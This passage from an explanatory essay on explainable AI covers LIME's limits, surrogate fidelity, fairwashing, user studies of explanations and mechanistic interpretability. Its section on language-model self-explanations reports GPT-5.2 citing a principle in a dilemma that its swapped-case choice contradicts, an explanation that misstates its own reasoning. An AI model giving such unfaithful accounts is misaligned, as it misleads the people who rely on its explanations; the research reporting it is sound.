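Plumb and colleagues reduce the residual risk by changing the black box. During training, they penalise the model for behaviour that a local linear surrogate cannot approximate. On seven regression datasets and a medical one, this improved local fidelity by at least 25% and made predictions slightly more accurate on average. The method requires control over training, so someone explaining an existing model must accept its residual risk or choose a richer class of surrogates.

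### The neighbourhood

Restricting the region changes the estimand even when the class stays the same. The lender's formula becomes 2x₁ + 3x₂ among applicants with x₃ = +1 and 2x₁ − x₂ among those with x₃ = −1. Both are linear, so a linear surrogate fitted to either half has perfect fidelity there. The weight on x₂ is 3 in the first half, −1 in the second and 1 overall. All three are correct for their regions, so a reported weight on x₂ is incomplete without the region.

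LIME makes the boundary gradual. Consider an applicant who answers yes, yes, no and has an output of 1. In this example, altered applicants are equally likely to take either value of each feature, and LIME multiplies an altered applicant's weight by w for every feature that differs from the original. With w = 1 all inputs count equally, and as w approaches 0 the nearest ones dominate. The average of each feature in the weighted sample moves from 0 towards the applicant's own value by m = (1 − w)/(1 + w). The best feature weights are then 2 for x₁, 1 − 2m for x₂ and 2m for x₃.

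| w | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight on x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| close to 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

Between the first and last rows of the table, x₂ goes from helping the applicant to hurting, and x₃ goes from being irrelevant to counting as much as x₁. The last row matches the effect of changing a single answer, because switching x₂ to no raises this applicant's output from 1 to 3. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the last row, while a wide neighbourhood suits a question about applicants in general.

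### The limit of LIME's weights

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives what the explanations from LIME's standard program for numerical tables converge to. By default, the program divides each feature into four ranges that hold equal shares of the data. To make an altered input, it picks one range at random for each feature and draws a value from it. It records a 1 if the value is in the same range as the original and a 0 otherwise, then fits a weighted linear model that predicts the black box's output from these ones and zeros.

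The distance weights depend on a *bandwidth*, which sets how quickly they fall. With p ranges and a large bandwidth, the weight on feature j converges to

β_j = p/(p − 1) · ( E[ f(X) | X_j in the same range as x_j ] − E[ f(X) ] )

The program draws the features independently, so the first average is the feature's partial dependence, averaged over one range. For the applicant with three yeses and p = 2, the weights are 4, 2 and 0, which equal the rises in the lender's partial dependence curves. In this limit, LIME estimates a quantity that can be defined statistically without reference to a surrogate.

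A feature that the model doesn't use gets a weight of 0, apart from sampling noise, and for a linear model each weight is proportional to the true coefficient. But the constant of proportionality depends on the ranges and can be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg explained one linear model at an input in the middle of data spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four ranges the weights were clearly different from zero, but with five they nearly all vanished. In that case the middle range has a mean of 0, and the other four have means of −8, −4, 4 and 8, which also average 0. LIME compares the middle range with the rest, so it correctly finds no difference. A user who takes the weight as a measure of the feature's importance would wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't matter.

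Two inputs in the same ranges also receive the same explanation, even if their outputs differ. Very similar inputs can receive quite different explanations if a boundary separates them. In a model of wine data, the sign of one weight changed with the bandwidth, as in the lender's table. Garreau and von Luxburg advise a large bandwidth, partly to avoid such reversals. A large bandwidth makes the explanation more stable by making it less local, so it doesn't suit an applicant who wants to know about their own case. Because the program ignores correlations between features, it queries the model on inputs that may never occur, as free resampling does.

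They also proved how many queries are enough for a given accuracy, but the number is far too large to be useful for planning. For three features, two ranges and outputs no larger than 5, the formula gives about 18 trillion queries to bring the weights within 0.4 of their limits with 95% confidence, even at a very large bandwidth. Yet the program's default of 5,000 is ample for the lender. *GLIME* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for binary features, where the sufficient number grows at least sixteenfold with every added feature. Both results are upper bounds, so LIME may need far fewer queries.

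More queries bring the surrogate closer to its limit, but that limit may fit the black box badly. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) showed that, in a simplified version of the method, the surrogate's local error generally stays above some positive amount.

### Why explanation methods disagree

Han and colleagues showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the black box near one input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they fit over and the loss they use to measure the fit. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features off and compare the two models' outputs. Others compare slopes, including SmoothGrad, which averages the black box's slopes at slightly altered inputs. On this account, two methods give different explanations because they approximate the black box in different places or measure the fit differently.

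Explanation methods can rank features differently even when the black box is linear. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the slopes are 3 and 1, which ranks x₁ first. A method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value returns 3 and 5, which ranks x₂ first. A slope is the change in f when the feature increases by one unit, while a product is the amount f would fall if the feature were set to zero. Han and colleagues prefer methods that recover the coefficients of a linear black box exactly, which favours the slopes on continuous data. Their test is a sensible minimum, but the products are more useful to someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed to the total.

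The researchers tested the explanation methods on a neural network trained to predict life expectancy from 20 features of countries. For 100 inputs, they disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. If a method ranks features well, these changes should be small. Methods based on switching features off did best when the researchers set features to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added random noise. A benchmark with only one kind of disturbance will therefore favour the methods based on it.

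Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. If even the best surrogate in the class has an error of at least d on some input, then any surrogate, however well it fits one neighbourhood, has an error of at least d somewhere in another. In the lender example with linear surrogates, d is 4 in squared error. The surrogate 2x₁ + 3x₂ is exact when x₃ = +1, but its squared error is 16 whenever x₃ = −1. They prove the theorem by building a neighbourhood around an input where the surrogate has such an error. That input may be far from the one being explained, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that works well in every small neighbourhood.

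Han and colleagues' framework does not cover several methods for explaining neural networks, including Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image. They also say little about whether people can follow a linear model with many features, and leave that question to user studies.

### Simplicity and error

One of Rudin's objections to post-hoc explanation applies to every surrogate. A surrogate that matched the black box on every input could replace it. Any other surrogate must sometimes be wrong about the black box, and its users can't tell when.

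For example, the lender's linear surrogate predicts an output of 1, and therefore approval, for an applicant who answers yes, no, yes. The real output is −1, so the lender refuses. Changing x₃ to no would raise the real output to 3 and win approval, but the surrogate gives x₃ no weight, so an applicant who relied on it would overlook the easiest remedy.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states the conflict between simplicity and accuracy as a theorem. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity K. For a limit of k bits, the explanation error is

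ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any g with K(g) ≤ k

This error never increases as k grows. Counting a decision tree's endings instead of a program's bits gives a version that anyone can check on the lender's decisions.

| Endings allowed | Smallest possible share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 0% |

Adding a third ending doesn't reduce the error, but adding a fourth eliminates it. An auditor who stopped at the third because it didn't help would have missed this.

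By Rao's theorem, any g with K(g) < K(f) must differ from f on some input. This follows almost directly from the definition of K, since a program for an exact copy of f is also a program for f. The theorem's consequences are limited. K measures the function rather than the network that computes it, so a short program may be able to reproduce a billion-parameter network exactly. The theorem also doesn't establish on how many inputs g must differ from f, or whether those inputs matter. In the earlier case where x₃ always equals x₂, the linear model 2x₁ + x₂ + 2 is wrong only for applicants who never occur. No general method can calculate K, so the theorem can't be used to calculate the error for a given network.

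Rao also considers functions whose outputs cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. For these, the complexity needed to stay within a given error grows exponentially with the number of features. For example, if a grid divides each feature into ten intervals, a table of outputs needs 100 cells for two features and ten billion for ten. For a fixed number of features, the complexity grows more slowly, as a power of one over the error. In the grid, that power is the number of features, so halving the error for ten features takes about a thousand times as many cells. Models with more structure than a bound on their slopes can take far fewer numbers to describe, such as eleven for a linear function of ten features.

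Local explanations can be much simpler than global ones, as the two halves of the lender's model illustrate. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error, but this applies only to rules that require an accurate explanation of the whole function. A rule that entitles an applicant to the reasons for one decision requires only a local explanation.

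### Surrogates as idealised models

Some philosophers accept that surrogates are partly false but argue that they can still explain a black box. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares them with the idealised models of science. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law still helps people understand how pressure depends on temperature, because the omitted details hardly matter for many gases. Fleisher argues that a surrogate can likewise give adequate understanding of a black box without perfect fidelity or a similar algorithm. According to *Idealization and Explainable AI*, an explanation should enable the people affected to understand why the system made its decision.

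Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, defends idealisation against Rudin's charge that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", but asks what separates good idealisations from deceptive ones. Her example of a failed idealisation comes from a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, the model cut off the spread of nitrogen from roads at 5 kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. According to *SIDEs*, RIVM later removed this simplification because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Falsehood alone can't be what makes an idealisation deceptive, since the ideal gas law is a good idealisation that also contains falsehoods.

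A better test is whether the distortion changes the answer to the question being asked. The 5-kilometre limit affected only one of the two sources whose shares people wanted to compare. The lender's linear surrogate drops the interaction between x₂ and x₃. This misleads someone asking about x₃ but not someone asking about the effect of x₁, which isn't part of the interaction.

This answers part of Rudin's objection, since an imperfect copy can be useful, but only to a user who knows where it fails. Physicists have measured the conditions under which the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, whereas the user of a surrogate often has only a single fidelity figure, averaged over many inputs. The user could catch the wrong prediction above by querying the black box once, on the applicant in question, and comparing its output with the surrogate's. This check wouldn't expose a surrogate that reaches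 the right output for the wrong reasons, which was Rudin's complaint about the linear model fitted to COMPAS.

### Fairwashing

A surrogate with high average fidelity can also be chosen to deceive. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) studied how a company that uses an unfair model could make itself look fair. The company searches for a surrogate that matches most of the model's decisions but treats two groups more equally than the model does, then presents that surrogate as the explanation.

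Aïvodji and colleagues trained random forests on two datasets. One forest used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other used criminal records from Florida to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. The surrogates were short lists of if-then rules. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, comparing men with women in the census data and racial groups in the criminal records. Their algorithm penalised unfairness, length and disagreement with the forest, and produced many candidate lists. From those with less than half the forest's unfairness, they picked the one with the highest fidelity.

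| Dataset | Unfairness of the black box | Unfairness of the surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The income result is more worrying, because a fidelity above 90% could easily satisfy an auditor. The reoffending surrogate disagrees with the forest about one person in four, which should make an auditor suspicious. Both surrogates also passed a check by a separate auditing tool, which ranked gender the second most influential feature in the income forest and the least influential in its surrogate.

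Explaining one decision at a time made the deception easier. For each rejected woman in the income data whose neighbourhood showed a clear gap between men and women, the algorithm searched for a rule list that gave her the same result as the forest and treated men and women in that neighbourhood alike. With the strongest penalty on unfairness, it found a list with no measured gap for each of these women. This is less surprising than the result for the whole group, because matching a single decision is a very weak requirement.

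If two groups are the same size and a surrogate disagrees with the black box on a share q of all people, its gap between the groups can differ from the black box's by as much as 2q. At a fidelity of 90.8%, that is 0.184, so the surrogate could show no gap even though the income forest has one of 0.13. Fidelity alone rules this out only when it is above 93.5%. The maximum difference is larger when the groups differ in size, because all the disagreements can fall on the smaller one.

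Rules fitted to the lender's model can reach the limit in both directions. Suppose x₁ is the protected attribute. The lender approves 75% of one group and 25% of the other, a gap of 50 percentage points. The rule "approve if x₁ is yes" agrees with the lender on six of the eight applicants and shows a gap of 100 points. The rule "approve if x₂ is yes" also agrees on six but shows no gap. A company could publish the second rule and truthfully report a fidelity of 75%. An auditor who can query the lender's model would find the gap by measuring it directly.

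## Explanations as an interface between a model and a person

Guidotti and colleagues define an explanation as an "interface" that must be both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. A decision tree with ten thousand leaves can match a black box on every input and still be useless to a loan officer who has five minutes to read it.

The demand for an accurate proxy is the surrogate view again, and Guidotti and colleagues measure the proxy's accuracy by fidelity. Comprehensibility is harder to measure because it depends on the reader. They mention the reader's time and expertise. Someone responding to a disaster needs a simple explanation, while a bank that takes days to process a loan can use a longer one. Experts may prefer a large, detailed model to a small one. They found that few papers took expertise into account and few measured how long people need to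 understand an explanation.

Most researchers use a model's size as a proxy for how easy it is to understand, counting the non-zero weights in a linear model, the levels of a tree or the conditions in a rule. Guidotti and colleagues consider this a rough approximation. In an ordered list of rules, for example, a case that satisfies the first rule requires only one check, however long the list is. People also differ in which form of the same model they find simplest. If a lender's model can be written as a formula with three terms or a tree with four endings, a reader who dislikes algebra will probably prefer the tree.

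Ghidini objects that the definition doesn't specify what an interface is, mathematically or algorithmically, or how to obtain one. That is true of the sentence she quotes, but the survey later gives a more formal version. Starting from a black box f and a set of inputs X, some process builds an interpretable predictor g, and a further step ε turns g into the explanation:

E = ε(g, X)

If g is a tree, ε might return the whole tree, the one path that a particular applicant follows, or a list of feature importances for readers who don't want a tree. The definition thus specifies both an object and a way to obtain it. The formal version also requires E to belong to a "human-interpretable domain", but the survey gives no test for membership. It lists trees, rules and linear models as forms that researchers consider understandable, then warns that all of them become unmanageable when too large.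 Ghidini's objection therefore still applies to comprehensibility.

### Predicting the model's answers

One way to test comprehension is to ask readers to predict what the model will do. A model is *simulatable* if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. The benefit of an explanation E is then the resulting improvement in those predictions:

gain = P( R(X, E) = f(X) ) − P( R(X) = f(X) )

Here R(X, E) is a reader's prediction for input X after studying the explanation, R(X) is the prediction without it, and f(X) is the black box's answer. This gain is as well defined as an importance score, but it depends on a population of readers, a model, and an input distribution. Researchers estimate it from a sample of readers and a sample of inputs, and both samples contribute to the error in the estimate.

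The lender approves four of the eight possible applicants, so a reader with no information gets four right on average. A reader with the linear surrogate 2x₁ + x₂ predicts approval whenever x₁ is yes, and gets six right. A reader with only the importance scores of 8, 10 and 8 cannot be sure of getting more than four right. The model −f has the same scores, because reversing the sign of every output does not affect the squared changes, but it makes the opposite decision for every applicant. Predictions that get six right for f therefore get two right for −f.

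| What the reader has | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 on average |
| Importance scores 8, 10 and 8 | no guarantee of more than 4 |
| Partial dependence curves | 6 |
| Linear surrogate 2x₁ + x₂ | 6 |
| Tree with four endings | 8 |

The partial dependence curves do as well as the surrogate because they show the direction of each feature's effect, and in this example they add up to the surrogate. Estimating the importance scores more precisely would not help the reader.

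The result also depends on which applicants the reader is tested on. The surrogate's two mistakes are both on applicants with x₃ = yes. If the test includes only applicants with x₃ = no, the reader gets all four right. If it includes only those with x₃ = yes, the reader gets two of four right, which is no better than guessing.

### An experiment with 32 students

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a neural network would classify film reviews as positive or negative, and others predicted whether a network would put a person's income above $50,000.

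In the *forward* test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its answers for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the *counterfactual* test, they saw an input with the network's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

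Several precautions made the results easier to interpret. Students never had to predict the network's answer on an explained input, because a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability, which reveals the answer. The network was right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half, so students could not succeed by working out the true answer. In the counterfactual test, the alteration changed the network's answer half the time.

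LIME improved accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points (95% interval ± 8.8), from an average of about 71% without explanations. In the counterfactual tests, explanations that compared the input with a similar known case, called a prototype, added 9.5 points (95% interval ± 8.6) to an average of about 63%. No other method clearly helped, nor did showing four kinds of explanation together.

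Even the two positive results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, covering five methods, two kinds of data and two kinds of test. The two p-values were 0.014 and 0.032, and neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, even for ten comparisons. The intervals are also wide, so the methods without a clear effect may still have helped. The experiment is better evidence that the benefits are hard to detect than that they don't exist.

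An explanation can be correct and still not help a person predict a model's answer. In one case, the network rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and students had to predict its answer after several changes to the review, including replacing "bittersweet" with "teary". Anchors, a method that looks for a condition under which the answer will probably stay the same, returned the presence of the word "bittersweet". The network rated the altered review negative, but the explanation didn't help students predict this because it only applied to reviews containing "bittersweet".

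Students also rated on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed the reasons for the network's answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted who would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. If there is no relationship, people's own reports are a poor measure of whether they understand an explanation.

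### When the model explains itself

Language models can write explanations of their own answers. These explanations are usually easy to read but not necessarily accurate, and the same prediction tests apply to them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. For example, the follow-up to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might be "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

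The volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth caution that the sample was too small to measure small effects well. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how the researchers had altered the question, so a different mix of questions would have produced a different average.

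The volunteers' written reasons help to explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, but they could also mislead. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a plausible detail drew a reader away from a correct prediction.

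Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers also give the explanation to a second model and measure how much it improves that model's predictions of the first model's outputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They converted records from seven datasets into written questions, such as whether a patient with a certain age, blood pressure and type of chest pain has heart disease. A language model answered each question and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer about another record that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

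They divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they eliminate a third of the errors, so the normalised gain is 1/3. For the lender's surrogate, the gain is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1/2. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The models included GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that a model has some knowledge of itself that an outsider lacks. But the same result could arise if a model's answers and explanations reflected the same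 learned associations, even if the model had no access to the process that produced a particular answer.

In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model being explained, all five reader models predicted wrongly after seeing the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, which the stated principle doesn't explain. But such cases did not generally point to hidden bias. On the income data, a change in education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant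 to the task.

It is unclear how far these gains would carry over to people. Hong and Roth also used language models as readers. The explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for the volunteers. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models first decided whether the material allowed a prediction at all, while people had to guess every time. But the models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. A large gain in a language model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the same explanation would also help a person a lot.

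When a model explains its answer by proposing a change that would reverse it, researchers can test the explanation more directly by making the change and asking the model again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the second question must be asked in a new conversation, because the original answer could otherwise influence the new one. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often proposed changes that reversed their answers. One style of prompt produced smaller changes that agreed better with human reasoning but reversed the model's answer less often.

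### Improving a decision

People often want an explanation because they have a decision to make. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures an explanation by how much it improves that decision. The analyst must first specify the possible states of the world, the available actions and the value of each action in each state. For a doctor considering a biopsy, the state is whether the patient has the disease, and the values might be 1 for a biopsy that finds it, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and a value in between for no biopsy.

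Guo and colleagues define three quantities. The *theoretic value* is the most that anybody could gain from the information in the case. If R_X is the expected score of an ideal decision maker who sees the features X, and R_∅ is that decision maker's score without them, the theoretic value is

Δ = R_X − R_∅

The *human-complementary value* is the part of the available information that people's own decisions don't reflect. The *behavioural value* is the actual difference between people's scores with and without the explanation, and measuring it requires an experiment.

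In a simple example, a reader predicts the lender's decisions and scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. An ideal decision maker scores 1/2 without the features and 1 with them, so the theoretic value is 1/2. A reader whose score rises from 1/2 to 3/4 with the linear surrogate has gained half of the theoretic value. Simulatability is the special case in which the decision is a prediction of the model's answer.

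Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the features and the model's prediction has no value to an ideal decision maker who already has both. They conclude that anyone who offers an explanation is assuming that people reason imperfectly. This result depends on the ideal decision maker also knowing how every combination of features relates to the state, which in the lender's case means knowing all eight decisions in advance. A newcomer who has never seen the lender's formula would still benefit from the surrogate even if they reasoned perfectly, so an explanation can be valuable just because its reader lacks information.

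The team then reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that LIME rated as important improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13. Showing two similar reviews improved it by 8 points. Highlighting random words improved it by 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 10.

The random highlights serve as a null model. They produced most of the same improvement, so LIME's choice of words may account for only a small part of its benefit. If LIME had been compared only with no highlights, the full 10-point improvement would have been attributed to it.

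In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than 2 points. According to Guo and colleagues, this was because people's own judgements already contained nearly all the relevant information the explanations could supply. A pilot study without explanations could have revealed this before the full experiment.

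They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations didn't significantly improve the decisions. That result is an average over many tasks, so explanations could still help with some of them, possibly including the hotel reviews.

A reader may also fail to use information that an explanation contains. In another test, Guo and colleagues used a language model in place of a human auditor to judge whether a small network had learned from toxic comments. The explanations listed the internal features most important to the network's output. Three features contained nearly all the information needed for the judgement, but they improved the auditor's accuracy by only 2 points, and five features improved it by 4. The researchers suggest training readers to use such explanations better, since adding more information would achieve little.

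Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is true. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and a loan officer in 70%. Any text that persuades the officer to copy the model every time will raise the officer's accuracy by 20 points, even if the text is false. Asking the officer to predict the model's next answer could expose the problem, because the text would not have improved those predictions. But an explanation that helps people predict the model may not help them notice when the model is wrong. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) addresses this gap with a version of SHAP that accounts for what the information reveals about the outcome as well as about the model's prediction. This version performed better than an existing explanation method, though the paper leaves its effect in real deployments to future work.

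### Who has to adapt

Ghidini criticizes human evaluation because its results vary with people's expertise and education. But if an explanation is an interface between a model and a person, that variation is part of what the experiment should measure. If an explanation helps data scientists but confuses loan applicants, averaging over both groups hides the difference.

Bordt and colleagues accept that readers differ, but they expect explanations to be useful mainly to experts, because students need training to interpret a p-value correctly and SHAP values are at least as complicated. They contrast this with a human-centred view, in which designers should adapt explanations to the people who will use them. In the most ambitious version of that view, a person could understand a model as they understand a colleague, by asking for reasons. Bordt and colleagues think human and algorithmic explanations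 are only superficially alike, but they agree with human-centred researchers that the work should start from the questions people have.

The experiments give each side some support. Hase and Bansal's students had some technical background and passed a screening test on the methods, yet most methods still had no clear effect. This counts against the idea that a little training is enough, but doesn't show what a professional statistician would have learned. The volunteers who became much more confident after reading GPT-4's fluent explanations illustrate the danger of making an explanation easy to read without making it informative. But training alone is not enough when the reader is a patient or a loan applicant, who is affected by the decision and has little reason to study statistics first.

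Some designers now use a language model as the interface. In *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026) built a system for doctors around a random forest that predicts diabetes. They note that a rule extracted from such a model may use a glucose threshold that appears in no medical guideline, which can confuse a clinician. Their system gives LIME's output to a language model that can look up medical texts, rewrite the explanation in plain language and answer questions.

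The language model also makes its own diagnosis from the patient's description and gives reasons for it. To guard against invented explanations, the system shows these reasons only if the language model's diagnosis matches the forest's, which happened for 82% of test patients. But the language model makes its diagnosis without seeing the forest's prediction or LIME's output. So the doctor sees the forest's prediction next to the language model's reasons for its own diagnosis, and the forest may have reached its prediction in a completely different way. The text may be comprehensible and medically sound without being an accurate proxy for the forest.

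Bordt and colleagues make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which they think people can interpret without specialised knowledge. An applicant who answered yes, no, yes can easily understand that the lender would have approved them if their third answer had been no. They may not realise that this advice applies only to them. A friend who answered no, yes, no would be approved if they changed their third answer from no to yes.

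## Explaining a network's internal workings: when several explanations fit equally well

The majority vote among x₁, x₂ and the product x₂x₃ reproduces all the lender's decisions, and so does the tree with four endings. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which procedure a neural network follows. They could predict every decision correctly and still be wrong about how the network reaches it.

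*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out a network's procedure from its internal computations. Researchers record the network's activations and also intervene by replacing an activation with another value and letting the rest of the computation continue. They often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. To test a proposed circuit, they switch off everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same.

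### Questions, permitted explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes all such methods in one framework that combines the surrogate and estimator views. An explanation is a surrogate for the network, and it may have to predict the results of interventions as well as ordinary outputs. The estimand is the best permitted surrogate, and an interpretability method is its estimator.

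A task in this framework has three parts. The distribution μ specifies which questions the explanation should answer and how much each one counts. The set ℰ contains the permitted explanations, and D measures the error of an answer. The risk of an explanation e is its expected error:

L_μ(e) = E[ D( q(f), S_e(q) ) ]

where the average covers questions q drawn from μ. Here q(f) is the true answer for the network f on a chosen distribution of inputs, and S_e(q) is the answer that e gives. The best explanation is the member of ℰ with the smallest risk, and that smallest risk is the residual risk.

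The lender's linear surrogate fits this pattern. The questions are what the model outputs for each of the eight applicants, ℰ contains the linear functions, and D is the squared error. The best explanation is 2x₁ + x₂, with a risk of 4. Importance scores also fit the pattern. If the only question in μ is how much a fresh draw of x₂ changes the output, and any number is allowed as an answer, the best explanation is 10.

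| Method | Questions | Permitted explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Which property of the input goes with these activations? | linear or other small classifiers | classification loss |
| Circuit discovery | What does the network output on these inputs? | parts of the network, run with everything else switched off | difference between the two outputs |
| Feature attribution | What is the output near this input? | sums of one contribution per feature | gap between the sum and the output |
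| Matching an algorithm to the network | What is the output after an activation from another input replaces the current one? | ways of pairing the algorithm's variables with parts of the network | share of wrong predictions |

Researchers can ask only a limited number of questions about a network and run it on a limited number of inputs for each. They therefore estimate the best explanation by choosing the one with the smallest average error on those runs.

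The framework is for testing claims about a network. The paper excludes exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses. It also excludes studies of human understanding and systems that researchers cannot describe as a causal model with a fixed distribution of inputs.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

The paper separates four failures, and a linear surrogate of the lender's model can suffer from all of them.

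*Estimation error* comes from limited data and from arbitrary choices in the analysis, such as the random seed. In the lender's case, it is the part of the error in the fitted weights that shrinks with more queries.

*Misspecification* means that even the best permitted explanation fits badly, as the best linear surrogate does here. The remedy is to allow a wider range of explanations.

*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Suppose again that x₃ always equals x₂ among the lender's applicants. The surrogates 2x₁ + x₂ + 2 and 2x₁ + x₃ + 2 both match every output, as does any other way of dividing the weight between x₂ and x₃. Even with unlimited applications, they would all fit equally well. A task is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the smallest risk, ignoring differences the researcher has declared unimportant.

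A *mismatch between estimand and claim* occurs when the measured quantity is not the one the claim is about. For example, an analyst might take the surrogate's weight of 0 on x₃ as proof that the model ignores x₃, or a researcher might take a successful probe for sentiment as proof that a network computes sentiment. The null-model test exposes many such cases.

The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest of the four and traces it to two sources. The first is *underspecification*, where the data cannot distinguish between explanations, as when x₂ and x₃ always agree. This mainly affects probes and feature attributions, and the usual remedy is to permit fewer explanations. The second is *overdetermination*, where the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects circuits, and the remedy is to ask more questions.

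### Two pathways to the same output

The paper illustrates overdetermination with a network small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either node alone is enough to produce it.

The permitted explanations are four circuits: {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit ∅. To run a circuit, we hold every node outside it at 0. A circuit's error is the share of inputs on which its output differs from the network's.

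Suppose the only question is what the network outputs for a given X. With B held at 0, circuit {A} outputs the value of A, which equals X, so its error is 0. The same is true of {B} with A held at 0. The circuit {A, B} contains both nodes, so its error is also 0. Only ∅ fails, because it returns 0 when X is 1.

Choosing the smallest of the three perfect circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping the names A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no other measure of simplicity can break the tie unless it depends on the names.

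More data cannot help a researcher choose among the three circuits, because only two inputs are possible and all three circuits agree with the network on both. Recording a million runs would eliminate sampling error but would not rule out any of the three explanations.

New questions do help, such as what the output is when we set A or B to a chosen value regardless of X. If a node lies outside a circuit, setting it has no effect on that circuit's output.

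| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Circuit {A} gives the wrong answer for setting B to 1 when X is 0 and for setting A to 0 when X is 1. If the five questions count equally, {A} and {B} each have a risk of 1/5, whatever the probability that X is 1. The risk of {A, B} is 0, so it is now the single best explanation.

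Whenever some permitted explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations or leave it unchanged. Researchers therefore cannot make an explanation unique by removing questions. They can make it unique by excluding the other perfect explanations from ℰ, but then they have assumed its uniqueness rather than discovered it.

The choice between these circuits can have practical consequences. Someone who wants a smaller network can keep A and delete B, but someone who deletes A to stop the behaviour will fail because B still produces it. In real networks, switching off an important component sometimes changes little because other components compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. The effect of switching off A is a well-defined estimand and equals 0 here, but that doesn't mean A plays no part in the behaviour.

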